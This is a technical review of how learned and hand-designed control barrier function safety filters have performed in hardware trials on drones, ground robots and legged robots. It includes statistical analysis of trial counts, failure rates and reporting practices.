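In Bhave and Khound's quadrotor simulations, a barrier became negative in 27 of 1,152 runs, but none of those runs ended in a collision. A paper could report this as 27 failures or as none. Trials on physical robots have the same ambiguity, because "the robot stayed safe" can mean the absence of any of four events:

- The robot touches something it should avoid, or falls over.
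- h drops below zero, so the robot has left the safe set.
- h is still positive but falls faster than the barrier condition allows.
- The robot reaches a state outside the region in which somebody checked the barrier.

Suppose an engineer treats the wall as if it were 10 cm closer than it is, to allow for small errors. For a robot that can brake at 2 m/s², the barrier is then

h = d − 0.1 − v²/4.

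Suppose a robot is driving toward a wall, and an engineer has proved its barrier function h valid for speeds up to 2.5 m/s. The filter runs with γ = 1. At 2.1 m from the wall and 2 m/s, h is 1 and the filter commands braking at 1 m/s². If the brakes respond late, the speed stays constant for a moment and h falls at a rate of 2, twice what the barrier condition allows, even though the robot still has plenty of room to stop. If it then brakes too weakly and stops 6 cm from the wall, h ends at −0.04, so the robot has left the safe set without touching anything. On another run, the robot rolls down a ramp and reaches 2.8 m/s at 4 m from the wall. It is still in the safe set, with h at 1.94, but the proof does not cover that speed.

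A robot can also collide without its own log showing a violation, because the software calculates h from the estimated state. If the camera overestimates the distance by 15 cm, the log shows h = 0.05 when the robot is against the wall. A separate measurement of the robot's position would reveal the error.

Negative values of h without contact are common on real robots. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025) flew a drone whose hand-designed barrier combines the 400 nearest obstacle points. In a forest with a slight wind, an operator deliberately steered it at trees and the ground. h often dropped below zero, but the drone kept the required distance from every obstacle point. Their h depends on velocity and acceleration as well as distance, so it can turn negative when the drone approaches too fast, before it is too close.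 Derajić and colleagues also report that a learned barrier on a ground robot took slightly negative values without a collision, because they had enlarged the radii of the robot and the pedestrians by a few centimetres.

### Which events contradict invariance

A robot that starts inside the safe set violates the invariance claim if its true state later gives a negative h. It also violates the claim if it touches an obstacle that h represents, because the safe set contains no states in which they touch. A correct proof about the model still holds after either event, but at least one of its premises, such as the assumed braking strength or the accuracy of the state estimate, was false for this robot on this run.

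A breach of the barrier condition at a positive h does not contradict invariance. In the example above, the breach disappears if the engineer chooses γ = 2, although the robot moves in exactly the same way. A breach can even be unavoidable and harmless, as in an example that Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) give in *On the Degree of Safety*. With one constant set to 1, their system is

ẋ = x(1 − x²) + xu, with |u| ≤ 0.25,

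and the state must stay within |x| ≤ 1. Under a command of zero it drifts outwards but never passes 1, where the drift vanishes. Yet with h = 1 − x² and γ = 0.25, no allowed command meets the barrier condition when |x| is between about 0.42 and 0.83. With γ = 0.5, some command meets it everywhere in the set. On a robot, breaches are still worth recording, because brakes that respond late far from the wall will also respond late near it.

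A robot that leaves the checked region with h still positive does not contradict the claim either, but the claim no longer applies.

The size of h is also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues prove that, given any valid barrier, an engineer can choose new positive values for h at a finite number of states inside the safe set and, with a suitable α, get another valid barrier with the same safe set. Multiplying h by 100 turns a minimum of −0.02 into −2, but the safe set stays the same and, with α(h) = γh, so do the commands that the filter allows. Readers can't compare minimum values of h between papers unless they also know the distances in metres.

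### Ten runs without a failure

The counting rule for random samples also applies to runs if the runs are independent and share one failure rate. The table gives the highest failure rate compatible with no violations at 95% confidence.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

(These are one-sided limits. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses a two-sided interval, which raises the limit for 20 runs to 16.8%.)

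Most trials are near the top of this table. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes three real flights among nine obstacles. Kim (2026) writes in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, a critique of barrier research, that demonstrations typically use 10 to 100 trials.

The runs are also often short. Ten 30-second runs total five minutes. If failures occur at a constant average rate, five minutes without one is compatible with a failure every 100 seconds on average.

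It is also doubtful that runs are independent, because they usually share a room, an operator and a battery charge. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) describes a pair of robot arms that had folded a shirt in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same software failed in all eight runs from the same starting arrangements. Another 20 runs before the reorganisation would have narrowed the confidence interval without revealing this problem.

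### Four failures in 16 outdoor tests

The best reference point for learned barriers is a set of field tests of a hand-designed one. Ho, Shih and colleagues (2020) at Carnegie Mellon University flew a quadrotor outdoors with an exponential barrier, a type of high-order barrier. The drone did all its computing on board and estimated its state from camera images. In *"Provably Safe" in the Wild*, they report that the drone failed to maintain safety in 4 of 16 tests.

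Four failures in 16 tests is a failure rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 52%. If the true rate were 7%, four or more failures would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and four or fewer would be equally rare if it were 52%.

Ho and colleagues name three main causes:

- sudden errors in the state estimate,
- outside disturbances that the controller did not account for,
- a delay between the commanded acceleration and the drone's response.

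All three concern the robot and its surroundings rather than the formula for h, so they would also affect a learned barrier on the same drone, as would any errors in its network.

Comparing the Carnegie Mellon tests with a small trial can't show much. Suppose a learned barrier completes ten flights without a failure, while the Carnegie Mellon tests had four failures in 16. If the true failure rates were the same, all four failures would still fall in the Carnegie Mellon tests by chance about 12% of the time.

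Hand-designed barriers have also done well outdoors. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), a pilot tried to fly a racing drone past a virtual wall, and the filter stopped it 1.7 m short. In another test, the drone fell at 60 km/h towards a virtual floor half a metre above the ground and stopped 1.8 m up. In four more flights, the drone encountered a barrier two to four times per flight and stayed safe every time. Counting each encounter as a trial would give a larger sample, but encounters within one flight share the same wind, calibration and battery, so they are not independent.

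### Robots that are safe by their physics

Some demonstrations would have succeeded with almost any filter. Kim calls a system passively safe if it stays in the safe set when the command is zero. When the obstacles stand still, a robot that drives at a commanded velocity and a robot arm whose software commands joint velocities both qualify, because a zero command stops them at once, at least in the model. The robot at the wall does not qualify, because its command is an acceleration and it keeps rolling when that is zero.

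Kim compared barriers with a naive geometric limit, which requires only that the next predicted position be outside every obstacle. For robots controlled by acceleration, the limit applies to the position predicted two steps ahead, because a command takes two steps to affect the position. The simulations had ten fixed obstacles and time steps of 0.01 seconds, with 100 runs per setting.

| Simulated system | Collisions with a barrier | Collisions with the naive limit |
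|---|---|---|
| Point with commanded velocity | 0% | 0% |
| Arm with commanded joint velocities | 0% | 0% |
| Point with commanded acceleration | 0% to 82%, depending on settings | 87% to 93% |

The naive limit lets the velocity-controlled point travel at its top speed of 5 m/s until it is 5 cm from an obstacle. This avoids collisions only because the model can stop instantly, so a collision-free record on such a system is weak evidence that the barrier works.

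The bottom row supports Kim's other complaint, that papers present candidates as valid barriers. All the barriers in that row were built with the same high-order method and differ only in the speed limit and in two rates, which Kim set equal to each other. No run ended in a collision when both rates were 1 or 2, but between 50% and 82% did when both were 5. The collisions prove that the faster settings are invalid. Kim points out that the slower settings could also be invalid, even though none of their runs ended in a collision.

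According to Kim, many flawed safety arguments follow the same pattern. A typical paper quotes the invariance theorem for the general model f(x) + g(x)u, picks a distance formula as h, puts it into a quadratic program and concludes that the robot is safe. It never shows that an allowed command exists at every state, so it assumes the safety it claims to prove. The experiments then model the robot as a point with a commanded velocity, for which the distance formula works.

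In *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024), a real quadrotor with a single barrier oscillated and left its safe set, for the same reason that Brunke and colleagues' drone chattered. The quadrotor stayed inside the set when it had several barriers.

The critique is weaker when obstacles move, because even a robot that can stop instantly can be hit while standing still. In Kim's simulated crowd of 20 moving obstacles, a velocity-controlled robot collided in 19.4% of 500 runs without a filter and in 10.8% with one. A physical robot also has inertia, even if its model assumes none, so a trial with commanded velocities tests whether the motors follow those commands closely enough. But only a comparison with the naive limit can show whether the barrier contributed anything.

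### What an informative trial reports

Runs with the filter off show whether the task was dangerous. If the planner would have stopped a metre from the wall anyway, ten safe runs with the filter on are no evidence that it works. A few runs can be convincing if the effect is large. If five of ten unfiltered runs end in a collision and none of ten filtered runs does, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Small improvements take far more runs to detect. *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 runs per controller to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

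In *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems* (2023), a small drone received a command that made it drop. Without a filter, it hit the floor. A filter based on a simple model failed to keep it in the safe set, but the same filter with a learned correction succeeded. Together, the three results show that the task was dangerous and that the correction mattered.

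A trial report should give the lowest value of h and the smallest distance in metres for each run. It should also give the intervention rate, which is the share of time steps on which the filter changed the command, and ideally the size of the change. Harms and colleagues colour the drone's path by how strongly the filter intervened, so readers can see which obstacles made it intervene. If the QP has a slack variable, the report should also give its largest value.

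A robot that starts every run far from the wall and at low speed may never come near the edge of the safe set, so some runs should start near that edge, with h just above zero. For comparing two filters, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend matching the starting conditions and alternating between the filters within one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running.

Finally, the report should describe every failure and its cause, as Ho and colleagues did, using criteria written before the first run. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two counted the run as a failure and one as a success. Observers can disagree in the same way about a drone that brushes a leaf and keeps flying.

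## How have learned barriers performed on drones?

Researchers have reported almost no collisions in drone flights with learned barriers. But there have been few flights, and many papers leave out how often the drones flew or how close they came to an obstacle. None of the studies below used a neural barrier with a formal proof of validity, and most modelled each drone as little more than a point that accelerates on command.

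### A point in place of a drone

A quadrotor's four propellers all push in the same direction relative to its body. To accelerate sideways, the drone has to tilt so that part of its thrust points sideways. If it also holds its height, an acceleration a takes a tilt θ with

tan θ = a/g,

where g is 9.8 m/s². An acceleration of 2 m/s², the limit in two of the filters below, takes a tilt of 11.5 degrees and only 2% more thrust than hovering.

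The filter can leave this tilt to a separate attitude controller. It sends the controller an acceleration or a velocity, and the controller tilts the drone within a fraction of a second. If the tilt changes much faster than the speed, the drone behaves almost like a double integrator, the same model as the robot at the wall but with more directions of travel. For flight at a constant height, this cuts the model from 12 or 13 state variables to four.

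With this approximation, the drone starts to brake late. If tilting acts like a delay of 0.1 seconds, a drone moving at 2 m/s travels another 20 cm first, which a modest safety margin can cover.

### Trials with repeated runs

The best-documented swarm trials come from *GCBF+* (2024), which trains a barrier and a controller together. Each drone's network uses only information about its immediate surroundings, so the same network works for swarms of different sizes. The learned controller chose the accelerations in flight, so the trials tested the controller and barrier as a pair rather than the barrier as a filter on a separate controller.

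The researchers flew Crazyflies, which are palm-sized research drones, using an indoor positioning system with four base stations. A laptop computed an acceleration for each drone 50 times a second. The drones' software also needed a target position and velocity, so the laptop simulated the point model 50 milliseconds ahead and sent the resulting position and velocity. The researchers did not change the manufacturer's onboard controller.

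In the main test, six drones started in a circle and each swapped places with the one opposite. They did this 32 times without a collision. If the runs were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. The paper plots the distribution of the smallest distances between drones, but its text gives no minimum. Eight more runs with large fixed obstacles also succeeded. These did not test real obstacle sensing, because a laptop calculated the laser readings from the drones' known positions. In other demonstrations, the drones avoided an extra drone that a person carried around on a tripod, and landed on moving ground robots. The paper doesn't give the number of these demonstrations.

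Li and colleagues tested their certified starting states in a race between two Crazyflies. The learned controller's drone started behind its rival and had to pass it on the way to a gate with a radius of 30 cm. In the model, each drone was a point in three dimensions, and the learned controller could command an acceleration of up to 1 m/s² along each axis. The rival's acceleration could differ from the prediction by up to 0.1 m/s². To stay out of the rival's downdraught, the drone had to keep a horizontal distance of at least 45 cm when the two were at the same height, and at least 63 cm when the rival was a metre above it.

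The drone overtook its rival from all 50 starting states. A few other flights ended in crashes, which Li and colleagues excluded as outliers and attributed to low batteries or to sunlight disturbing the Vicon motion-capture cameras that tracked the drones. Excluding them is reasonable for a test of the certificate, which assumes working motors and a known state, but an estimate of how often the drone crashes should include them. Without the crashes, 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. The paper doesn't give the number of crashes, but three in 53 flights, for example, would raise that limit to 14%.

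### Demonstrations without a count

So and colleagues flew two custom quadcopters near Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that served as the moving obstacle. The drones had the same task and unsafe original controller as in the simulation. The filter sent velocity commands, and its model included the drones' slow response to them. A barrier trained on this model has to intervene early, because the drones cannot change course quickly.

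The drones avoided Spot and stayed within radio range of each other. According to So and colleagues, model errors were not a major problem in these flights. In describing the experiment, they refer readers to a video and do not report the number of runs, the smallest distance or the source of the state estimates.

Derajić and colleagues tested their pairwise barrier, CN-CBF, on a Crazyflie among five other drones that flew between fixed waypoints. The filter modeled all the drones as points in a plane, with its own drone's acceleration limited to 2 m/s² along each axis. They also tested two hand-designed filters on the same task, one using a high-order barrier and the other a collision cone, which keeps the drone's relative velocity from pointing at an obstacle. The Crazyflie collided when using either hand-designed filter, but not when using CN-CBF.

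The paper does not report the number of runs. In the later dissertation, Derajić describes the test as a demonstration in a single challenging scenario, not a statistical comparison. If all three filters were equally good, each flew once, and only one avoided a collision, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the learned one.

### Barriers built from onboard sensors

In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) used a quadrotor that detects obstacles with an onboard laser scanner (LiDAR). The quadrotor weighs 2.58 kg and is about half a metre wide. The network takes in the drone's motion and 32 distances in a horizontal plane, each up to 4 m, and needs no map.

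The barrier condition is hard to compute because h depends on the scan, which changes as the drone moves. Computing ḣ therefore requires predicting how the scan will change. Harms and colleagues avoid this prediction by treating each scan as a small, fixed map with its own safe set. When a new scan arrives, the filter adopts it only if the drone's current state is safe according to that scan. Otherwise, the filter keeps the old scan and estimates how far the drone has moved since it was taken. If every scan gives a valid barrier, the drone always remains in at least one safe set.

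The proof assumes that the learned barrier is valid, but the network does not quite achieve this. The researchers tested it on 1,000 new scans with 256 random states each. h was positive at 0.084% of the states inside obstacles, so the learned safe set overlapped the failure set. The barrier condition failed at about 2,900 states (1.1%) when the drone followed the controller trained alongside the barrier. Another command might have satisfied the condition at some of these states.

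The drone then flew in two experiments. In a corridor full of obstacles, the original controller commanded a forward acceleration of 2 m/s² throughout. The filter steered the drone around the obstacles and stopped it in front of the last one, and h never became negative. In a forest, a person tried to fly the drone into tree trunks and foliage, and the filter braked the drone or turned it away each time. The paper reports no collisions, but it doesn't give the minimum clearance in metres.

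*ORN-CBF* (2025), an earlier method from Derajić's group, flew on a Crazyflie with only four laser distance sensors. A ground computer updated an obstacle map ten times a second and ran the filter. The drone avoided the obstacles, but the description of these flights gives no count.

| Study | State estimates | Check before flight | Runs | Smallest distance or h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GCBF+* | Indoor positioning system | Simulation | 32 and 8, no collisions | Plotted only |
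| Li and colleagues | Motion capture | Proof about the model, for the starting states | 50 successes, "a few" crashes excluded | Not given |
| So and colleagues | Not given | Simulation | Not given | Not given |
| Derajić and colleagues | Not given | Simulation | Not given, no collision with CN-CBF | Plotted only |
| Harms and colleagues, 2024 | Onboard LiDAR | Violation rates at random states | 2, no collisions | h ≥ 0 in the corridor |
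| *ORN-CBF* | Not given, obstacles from onboard lasers | Simulation | Not given | Not given |

### No flight with a verified neural barrier

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no drone flight with a formally verified neural barrier, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest match is Bhave and Khound's simulated quadrotor, which used a barrier that had passed statistical tests. The drone once spent seven time steps outside the region of states they had checked, with a tilt of 29.6 degrees about one axis.

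The number of state variables doesn't explain the gap for every barrier. CN-CBF's network takes four inputs, and the checkers described earlier have proved neural barriers valid for models with four to eight state variables. Checking CN-CBF therefore looks feasible, although the check would also have to cover every motion the other drone might make. The 2024 network of Harms and colleagues is much harder to check because it has 36 inputs: 32 distances, two coordinates and two velocities. *GCBF+* describes formal verification of its own networks as difficult, if not impossible, because the general problem is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves all cases quickly.

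Even a proof would cover only the point in the model, not how closely a tilting drone follows it.

### What did learning add?

CN-CBF's success over the two hand-designed filters may have more to do with motor limits than with learning. The high-order filter in that test used gains of 3 and 2. With a gain of 3, its first condition allows a closing speed of up to three times the distance, for example 1.8 m/s at 0.6 m. If the other drone keeps a constant velocity, braking at 2 m/s² takes 0.81 m to bring that closing speed to zero, which is more than the 0.6 m available. A hand-designed barrier based on stopping distance would not allow that speed so close to the other drone. CN-CBF also merged all the obstacles into one barrier, while the other filters used a separate barrier for each. Because of these two differences, the flight doesn't show how much learning contributed.

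The *GCBF+* researchers did compare their method with a hand-designed barrier that accounts for limited acceleration, although only in simulation. For two drones of radius r whose centres are a distance D apart, it limits the closing speed to

√(4a(D − 2r)).

If two drones approach each other and each can brake at up to 1 m/s², their closing speed can fall at 2 m/s², so with a gap of 1 m they can stop in time from a closing speed of at most 2 m/s. When a drone has several neighbours, the quadratic program (QP) may still have no solution, and the drone then brakes as hard as it can. Close to 100% of the simulated drones stayed safe with this method, but many never reached their goals. Learning mainly helped the drones get past each other.

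Harms and colleagues provided a fairer hardware comparison in 2025, when they flew the quadrotor from the 2024 experiments with their hand-designed composite barrier, again in an obstacle-filled corridor and a forest. In the corridor, the controller commanded a steady 1 m/s. The filter steered the drone around some obstacles and over another, then held it in a hover at the dead end. The drone always kept the required distance from every mapped obstacle point, although h sometimes dipped slightly below zero.

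The drone didn't collide in two flights with each barrier, but that is too few flights to tell which is safer. The learned barrier works from a single scan and accounts for the 2 m/s² acceleration limit. The hand-designed barrier requires a map and places no upper limits on its commands. However, it requires no training and can also avoid obstacles by climbing.

Some of the more informative flight reports also come from hand-designed filters. In *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026), a drone explored a hall on its own in three runs of up to two minutes and touched nothing. The smallest clearance was 25 cm, 3 cm more than the drone's radius. One of the barriers briefly became negative in that run because it included a 35 cm safety margin. None of the learned-barrier studies above states a minimum clearance in its text. None of them reports a test at speeds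 like those of the racing drone in the previous section, which a hand-designed filter caught in a dive at 60 km/h.

### When the point model stops working

Harms and colleagues measured the cost of ignoring the tilt in their 2024 simulations. A drone accelerated constantly towards pillars and walls, so without the filter every run ended in a collision. Adding a delay of 0.1 seconds to represent the tilting motion gave these collision rates, with the same sensor noise in both cases:

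| Pillars | No delay | 0.1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The drone collided less often when there were more pillars, perhaps because it had less room to build up speed.

Modelling the drone as a point is less accurate for harder manoeuvres. Accelerating horizontally at 10 m/s² takes a tilt of about 46 degrees and 43% more thrust than hovering. To switch from full acceleration to full braking, the drone has to rotate by 91 degrees, compared with 23 degrees at 2 m/s², but the model assumes that the switch is instant. Horizontal acceleration and climbing also draw on the same thrust, so separate limits for each direction no longer describe what the drone can do.

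Engineers can include the tilt in the model. The 2025 filter of Harms and colleagues commands rotation rates and changes in thrust, and accounts for how these gradually alter the drone's acceleration. The filter in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* commands thrust and torque. Its barrier is fourth-order because position must be differentiated four times before the torque appears. In the paper's three real flights, the reference path ran straight through several obstacles, and the filter steered the drone around them. The filter ran on board at 250 Hz, with state estimates from motion capture at 240 Hz. Both of these barriers are formulas. A learned barrier for the full model would have to handle 12 or 13 state variables, which is too many for grid solvers and most formal checks.

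A more detailed model of the drone doesn't help against outside forces. A sideways force of 0.1 N accelerates a 38-gram drone at 2.6 m/s², which is more than the CN-CBF filter can command along one axis. *LBA-CBF* (2026) keeps the point model but estimates this force during flight. At each step, the software compares the drone's recent motion with the motion that each of 250,000 possible combinations of horizontal force would have produced, and the filter uses the best match.

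The researchers tested this filter on a Crazyflie near a cylindrical obstacle, first in wind and then with a load swinging from a rope. The filter kept the drone safe while the load swung, and they then cut the rope in mid-flight to change the forces abruptly. Pan and colleagues handled the same problem in their wind tests by training a neural network to learn the model error. Both studies used learning or estimation to correct the model of the drone, so their results are evidence for adaptive filters, not for learned barriers.

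## How have learned barriers performed on ground robots?

In published trials, a delivery robot with learned barriers drove around pedestrians and fixed obstacles without a reported collision, although its barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero. A filter that imitates a barrier using only camera images cut collisions from 51 in one set of 90 runs to 19 in another. Ground robots are in some ways easier to protect than drones, because most can stop and four or five state variables are enough to describe the robot and one pedestrian. The main difficulty is predicting what the pedestrian will do.

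### Ten trials with pedestrians

Derajić and colleagues tested VertexCBF on a delivery robot that detects pedestrians with LiDAR and stereo cameras. A planner without collision avoidance drove the robot towards a goal while one or two pedestrians deliberately cut across its path. The robot avoided collisions in all ten trials.

The barrier's five inputs are the pedestrian's relative position (two numbers), the pedestrian's relative heading, and the speeds of the robot and the pedestrian. The model treats the robot as an ideal unicycle, which moves exactly where it points and turns exactly as commanded. It can drive at up to 1.5 m/s and accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². The modelled pedestrian walks in a straight line at constant speed.

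Most of these assumptions did not hold in the trials. The real robot is skid-steered, so it turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds, which makes the tyres slip. Its motors and perception software respond late. A pedestrian trying to intercept a robot also changes direction.

Before the trials, the researchers checked the barrier only in simulation. Of the five-second runs that started in states classed as safe, 0.16% ended in a collision.

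In the one trial that Derajić and colleagues plot, h stayed near zero and became slightly negative as the pedestrians passed. The paper and its appendix do not give the lowest value of h or the number of trials in which it became negative. Derajić and colleagues attribute the negative values to differences between the model and the real robot. They rule out an infeasible QP because it had a slack variable, but the dips could also have come from moments when no allowed command satisfied the barrier condition. They do not report the size of the slack, which would help show whether this happened.

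Ten safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Every run used the filter, and in his dissertation Derajić calls the trials a deployment demonstration, not a controlled comparison. A person can also step aside at the last moment and prevent a collision that the filter would have allowed.

### What the buffer contributed

During training, the radii of the robot and the pedestrian were each 5 cm larger than in reality, so the model counts a collision when the two are still 10 cm apart.

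This buffer enlarges the radii, which lowers every distance margin by 10 cm and so lowers an exact Hamilton-Jacobi value function h by 0.10 at every state. If h is −0.04, the robot can still pass the pedestrian with 6 cm to spare, provided the model is right.

The robot therefore crossed a limit that the researchers had set 10 cm inside the real one, and a small dip below zero did not mean that a collision had become unavoidable. With the true radii, the same tyre slip and delays might have carried the robot past the real limit. The researchers ran no trials without the buffer, which would be the only way to show whether this would have led to contact.

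At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the 50 ms delay from the earlier braking example would use up the whole 10 cm buffer.

The lowest value of h would have been informative here, because in the residual form h never exceeds the distance margin c. If h stayed above −0.10 throughout a run, the robot and the pedestrian did not touch, as long as the position estimates were correct.

Derajić's group had already tried CN-CBF on the same kind of delivery robot. In their model, the filter commands the robot's speed directly, and the pedestrian may turn. They plot one successful run and do not say how many there were. Again h became slightly negative, which they attribute to model error and noisy measurements. They again credit a buffer with preventing contact.

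They also plot the distance margin but do not state in the text whether it became negative. If it stayed positive, the robot never entered the buffer, and the buffer helped only by making the filter act earlier.

CN-CBF's smooth minimum also produces some harmless negative values. If the barriers for two pedestrians are both 0.10, the combined value is −0.07, even though the robot is inside both safe sets.

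### Barriers for unfamiliar places

*ORN-CBF* handles fixed obstacles that the robot has never seen, such as a wall or a stack of boxes, which a barrier for pedestrians does not cover. It generates a new barrier from each local map. A large network, called a hypernetwork, takes the map as input and outputs the weights of a much smaller network. The smaller network represents the correction r in the residual form, and the filter evaluates this network 200 times a second.

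Splitting the work between a large and a small network saves a lot of computation because the large network runs only once per map. In an earlier version that Derajić built for a planner, the large network had about 4.8 million parameters and the small one had 3,601. Generating a safe set took about 2 ms, compared with about one second for a grid solver.

The researchers trained the barrier on synthetic warehouse maps and put it on the delivery robot without further training. The robot drove at a constant speed, so it could avoid obstacles only by steering. Each method had ten runs among randomly placed obstacles:

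| Method | Successful runs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Planner that keeps its distance from obstacles | 2 |
| Planner that also limits how fast the distance may shrink | 4 |
| Planner with a learned safe set for the end of its plan | 7 |
| First planner with the ORN-CBF filter | 10 |
| First planner with a learned filter not in residual form | 10 |

The filter clearly helped the first planner. If it had made no difference, a gap as large as 10 to 2 would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The lead over the planner with a learned safe set is less certain, because a lead that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The filter did equally well without the residual form, so the trials show no benefit from it.

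However, the first planner planned only one second ahead, on a robot that could not brake. In Derajić's earlier experiments with this robot, the modeled robot drove at 0.5 m/s and turned at no more than 0.25 radians per second. At full steering, such a robot moves only 6 cm sideways in one second, compared with 54 cm in three, so a planner with a one-second horizon responds to most obstacles too late. In those experiments, extending the same planner's horizon from one second to three raised its success from 0 to 7 out of 10, while average computing time rose only from 4.6 to 6.5 ms. Part of the filter's advantage in the later trials therefore probably came from the planner's short horizon.

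The two filters' barrier values occasionally became slightly negative in these trials as well, and a safety margin around the obstacles again prevented contact.

The safety argument also holds only if new obstacles first appear at the edge of the map, where the robot still has room to react. A box hidden behind a corner can appear much closer, and the filter then switches to a new barrier that may already be negative at the robot's current state. The method also treats every obstacle as fixed, so it does not cover pedestrians.

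### Filtering from camera images alone

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest hardware trial here. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, they trained a network to imitate a filter with a hand-designed barrier, so the robot did not use a learned barrier while it drove.

The original filter, called the teacher, runs in a photorealistic simulation where every obstacle's position is known. The network, called the student, receives three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the requested command, and outputs a corrected command. It needs no map, distance sensor or QP, and runs in 9.2 ms on the robot's computer.

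The main difficulty is that the student can only learn decisions it could make from its images. Yoo and colleagues therefore let the teacher react to a person only if the person was visible in at least one of the three images. The teacher also adds a margin for errors in the person's estimated velocity, which allows more for changes in speed than in direction. In simulation, removing this margin raised the share of runs in which the student's robot hit a person from 10.8% to 15.3%. Yoo and colleagues do not claim that the margin guarantees any probability of safety.

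A second difficulty is that the teacher rarely intervenes, so a network could score well by copying the requested command without using the images. To prevent this, the researchers also trained the network to detect whether a person was in view, and gave it many alternative commands for each scene, labelled with the teacher's corrections.

The hardware trials used a small wheeled robot in three places, with three existing navigation programs and five people who did not appear in the training data. Each combination had ten runs with the filter and ten without:

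| Outcome | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 37 | 62 |
| Hit a fixed obstacle | 22 | 9 |
| Hit a person | 29 | 10 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 9 |

These runs show that the task was dangerous and that the filter made it much safer, but the collision rate with the filter on was still 21% (95% confidence interval about 13% to 31%).

In simulation, the teacher collided in 8.5% of runs despite having exact positions for the people it was allowed to see, so better imitation alone would not remove all the collisions. The student collided in 14% of runs, so imitation added some failures, and the move to real robots probably added more.

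The filter did not always increase clearance when it reduced collisions. With one of the navigation programs outdoors, it reduced collisions from six to two in ten runs, but average clearance fell from 13 cm to 7 cm. These averages count every failed run as zero. Among successful runs alone, they correspond to about 43 cm without the filter and 14 cm with it. Average clearance rose in most other settings.

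The student has been trained separately for each place using a reconstruction of that place. It also has no function h, so the barrier checks described earlier do not apply to it.

The four sets of trials compare as follows:

| Filter | Motion in the model | Sensing | Check before the trials | Runs with filter | Lowest h | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VertexCBF | Robot can brake, pedestrian walks straight | LiDAR and stereo cameras | Simulated runs | 10 | Slightly negative | 0 |
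| CN-CBF | Robot cannot stop, pedestrian can turn | LiDAR and stereo camera | Simulated runs | Not given | Slightly negative | 0 in the plotted run |
| ORN-CBF | Constant speed, fixed obstacles | LiDAR | Simulated runs | 10 | Slightly negative | 0 |
| Yoo and colleagues | Robot can brake, moving person (teacher only) | One camera | Simulated runs | 90 | No h | 19 |

### Would a proof be feasible?

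Nobody formally verified any of these filters before the trials. Derajić says the experiments support the barrier condition but do not verify it, and names verification as a next step.

Proving the VertexCBF pedestrian barrier valid looks feasible. Its network has five layers of 32 neurons, and the barrier has only one more state variable than the cart-pole barrier that Vertovec and colleagues proved valid. The proof would cover one pedestrian walking in a straight line, but not two pedestrians at once or one who turns.

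ORN-CBF is harder to verify because its barrier changes with every map. A checker would have to prove each new barrier valid while the robot is moving, or prove that the hypernetwork produces a valid barrier for every map it might receive.

### When stopping is not enough

A wheeled robot near fixed obstacles is safe when stopped, so a filter can fall back on braking when its sensors fail or its constraints conflict, if it starts braking early enough. In the VertexCBF model, the robot needs 1.1 m to stop from its top speed of 1.5 m/s.

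CN-CBF and ORN-CBF lack this option, because the robot in their models always keeps moving. This makes their tests harder.

Stopping can also keep the robot from finishing its task. In trials by Yoo and colleagues, the number of runs that timed out rose from two to nine with the filter on. They attribute the increase to the filter slowing the robot in crowded areas.

A pedestrian can also walk into a stopped robot, and neither pedestrian model assumes that the person will avoid it. A stopped robot in someone's path may therefore have a negative h, because it cannot drive out of the way in time.

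Limits on how people move are hard to choose. At 1.2 m/s, CN-CBF's turning limit of 0.35 radians per second corresponds to walking around a circle of radius 3.4 m, but people can turn much more sharply. Allowing for every possible turn would make the robot keep a large distance from everyone. Derajić and colleagues suggest recording pedestrians where the robot will work and choosing limits that cover most of their movements. Any guarantee would then exclude the remaining movements.

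In simulated crowds, a robot using CN-CBF reached its goal without a collision in about 95% of runs with five pedestrians, 92% with ten and 82% with fifteen. Derajić suspects that the failures involved pedestrians who together blocked every way out, turned more sharply than the model allows, or were detected too late. The simulated robot detected people within 3.3 m. A robot driving at 1 m/s and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s would cover that distance in 1.3 seconds.

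The same errors would be more dangerous at higher speeds. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cross the delivery robot's 10 cm buffer in about 7 ms and, braking at 6 m/s², would need 16 m to stop.

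## How have learned barriers performed on legged robots?

In the largest of the hardware trials below, a four-legged robot with a learned barrier collided once in 50 runs on an ordinary floor and nine times in 50 runs on a floor with an oily patch. The papers on humanoids describe successful runs without giving a count. Only two of the studies used a learned barrier while the robot moved. The others used hand-written barriers and learned something else, such as how badly the legs follow commands.

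### Why legs make safety harder

Legged robots have too many state variables for the region-by-region proofs described earlier, and their motion changes abruptly when a foot strikes the ground. They also cannot change their horizontal speed while all their feet are in the air, so a command to brake has no effect until they land.

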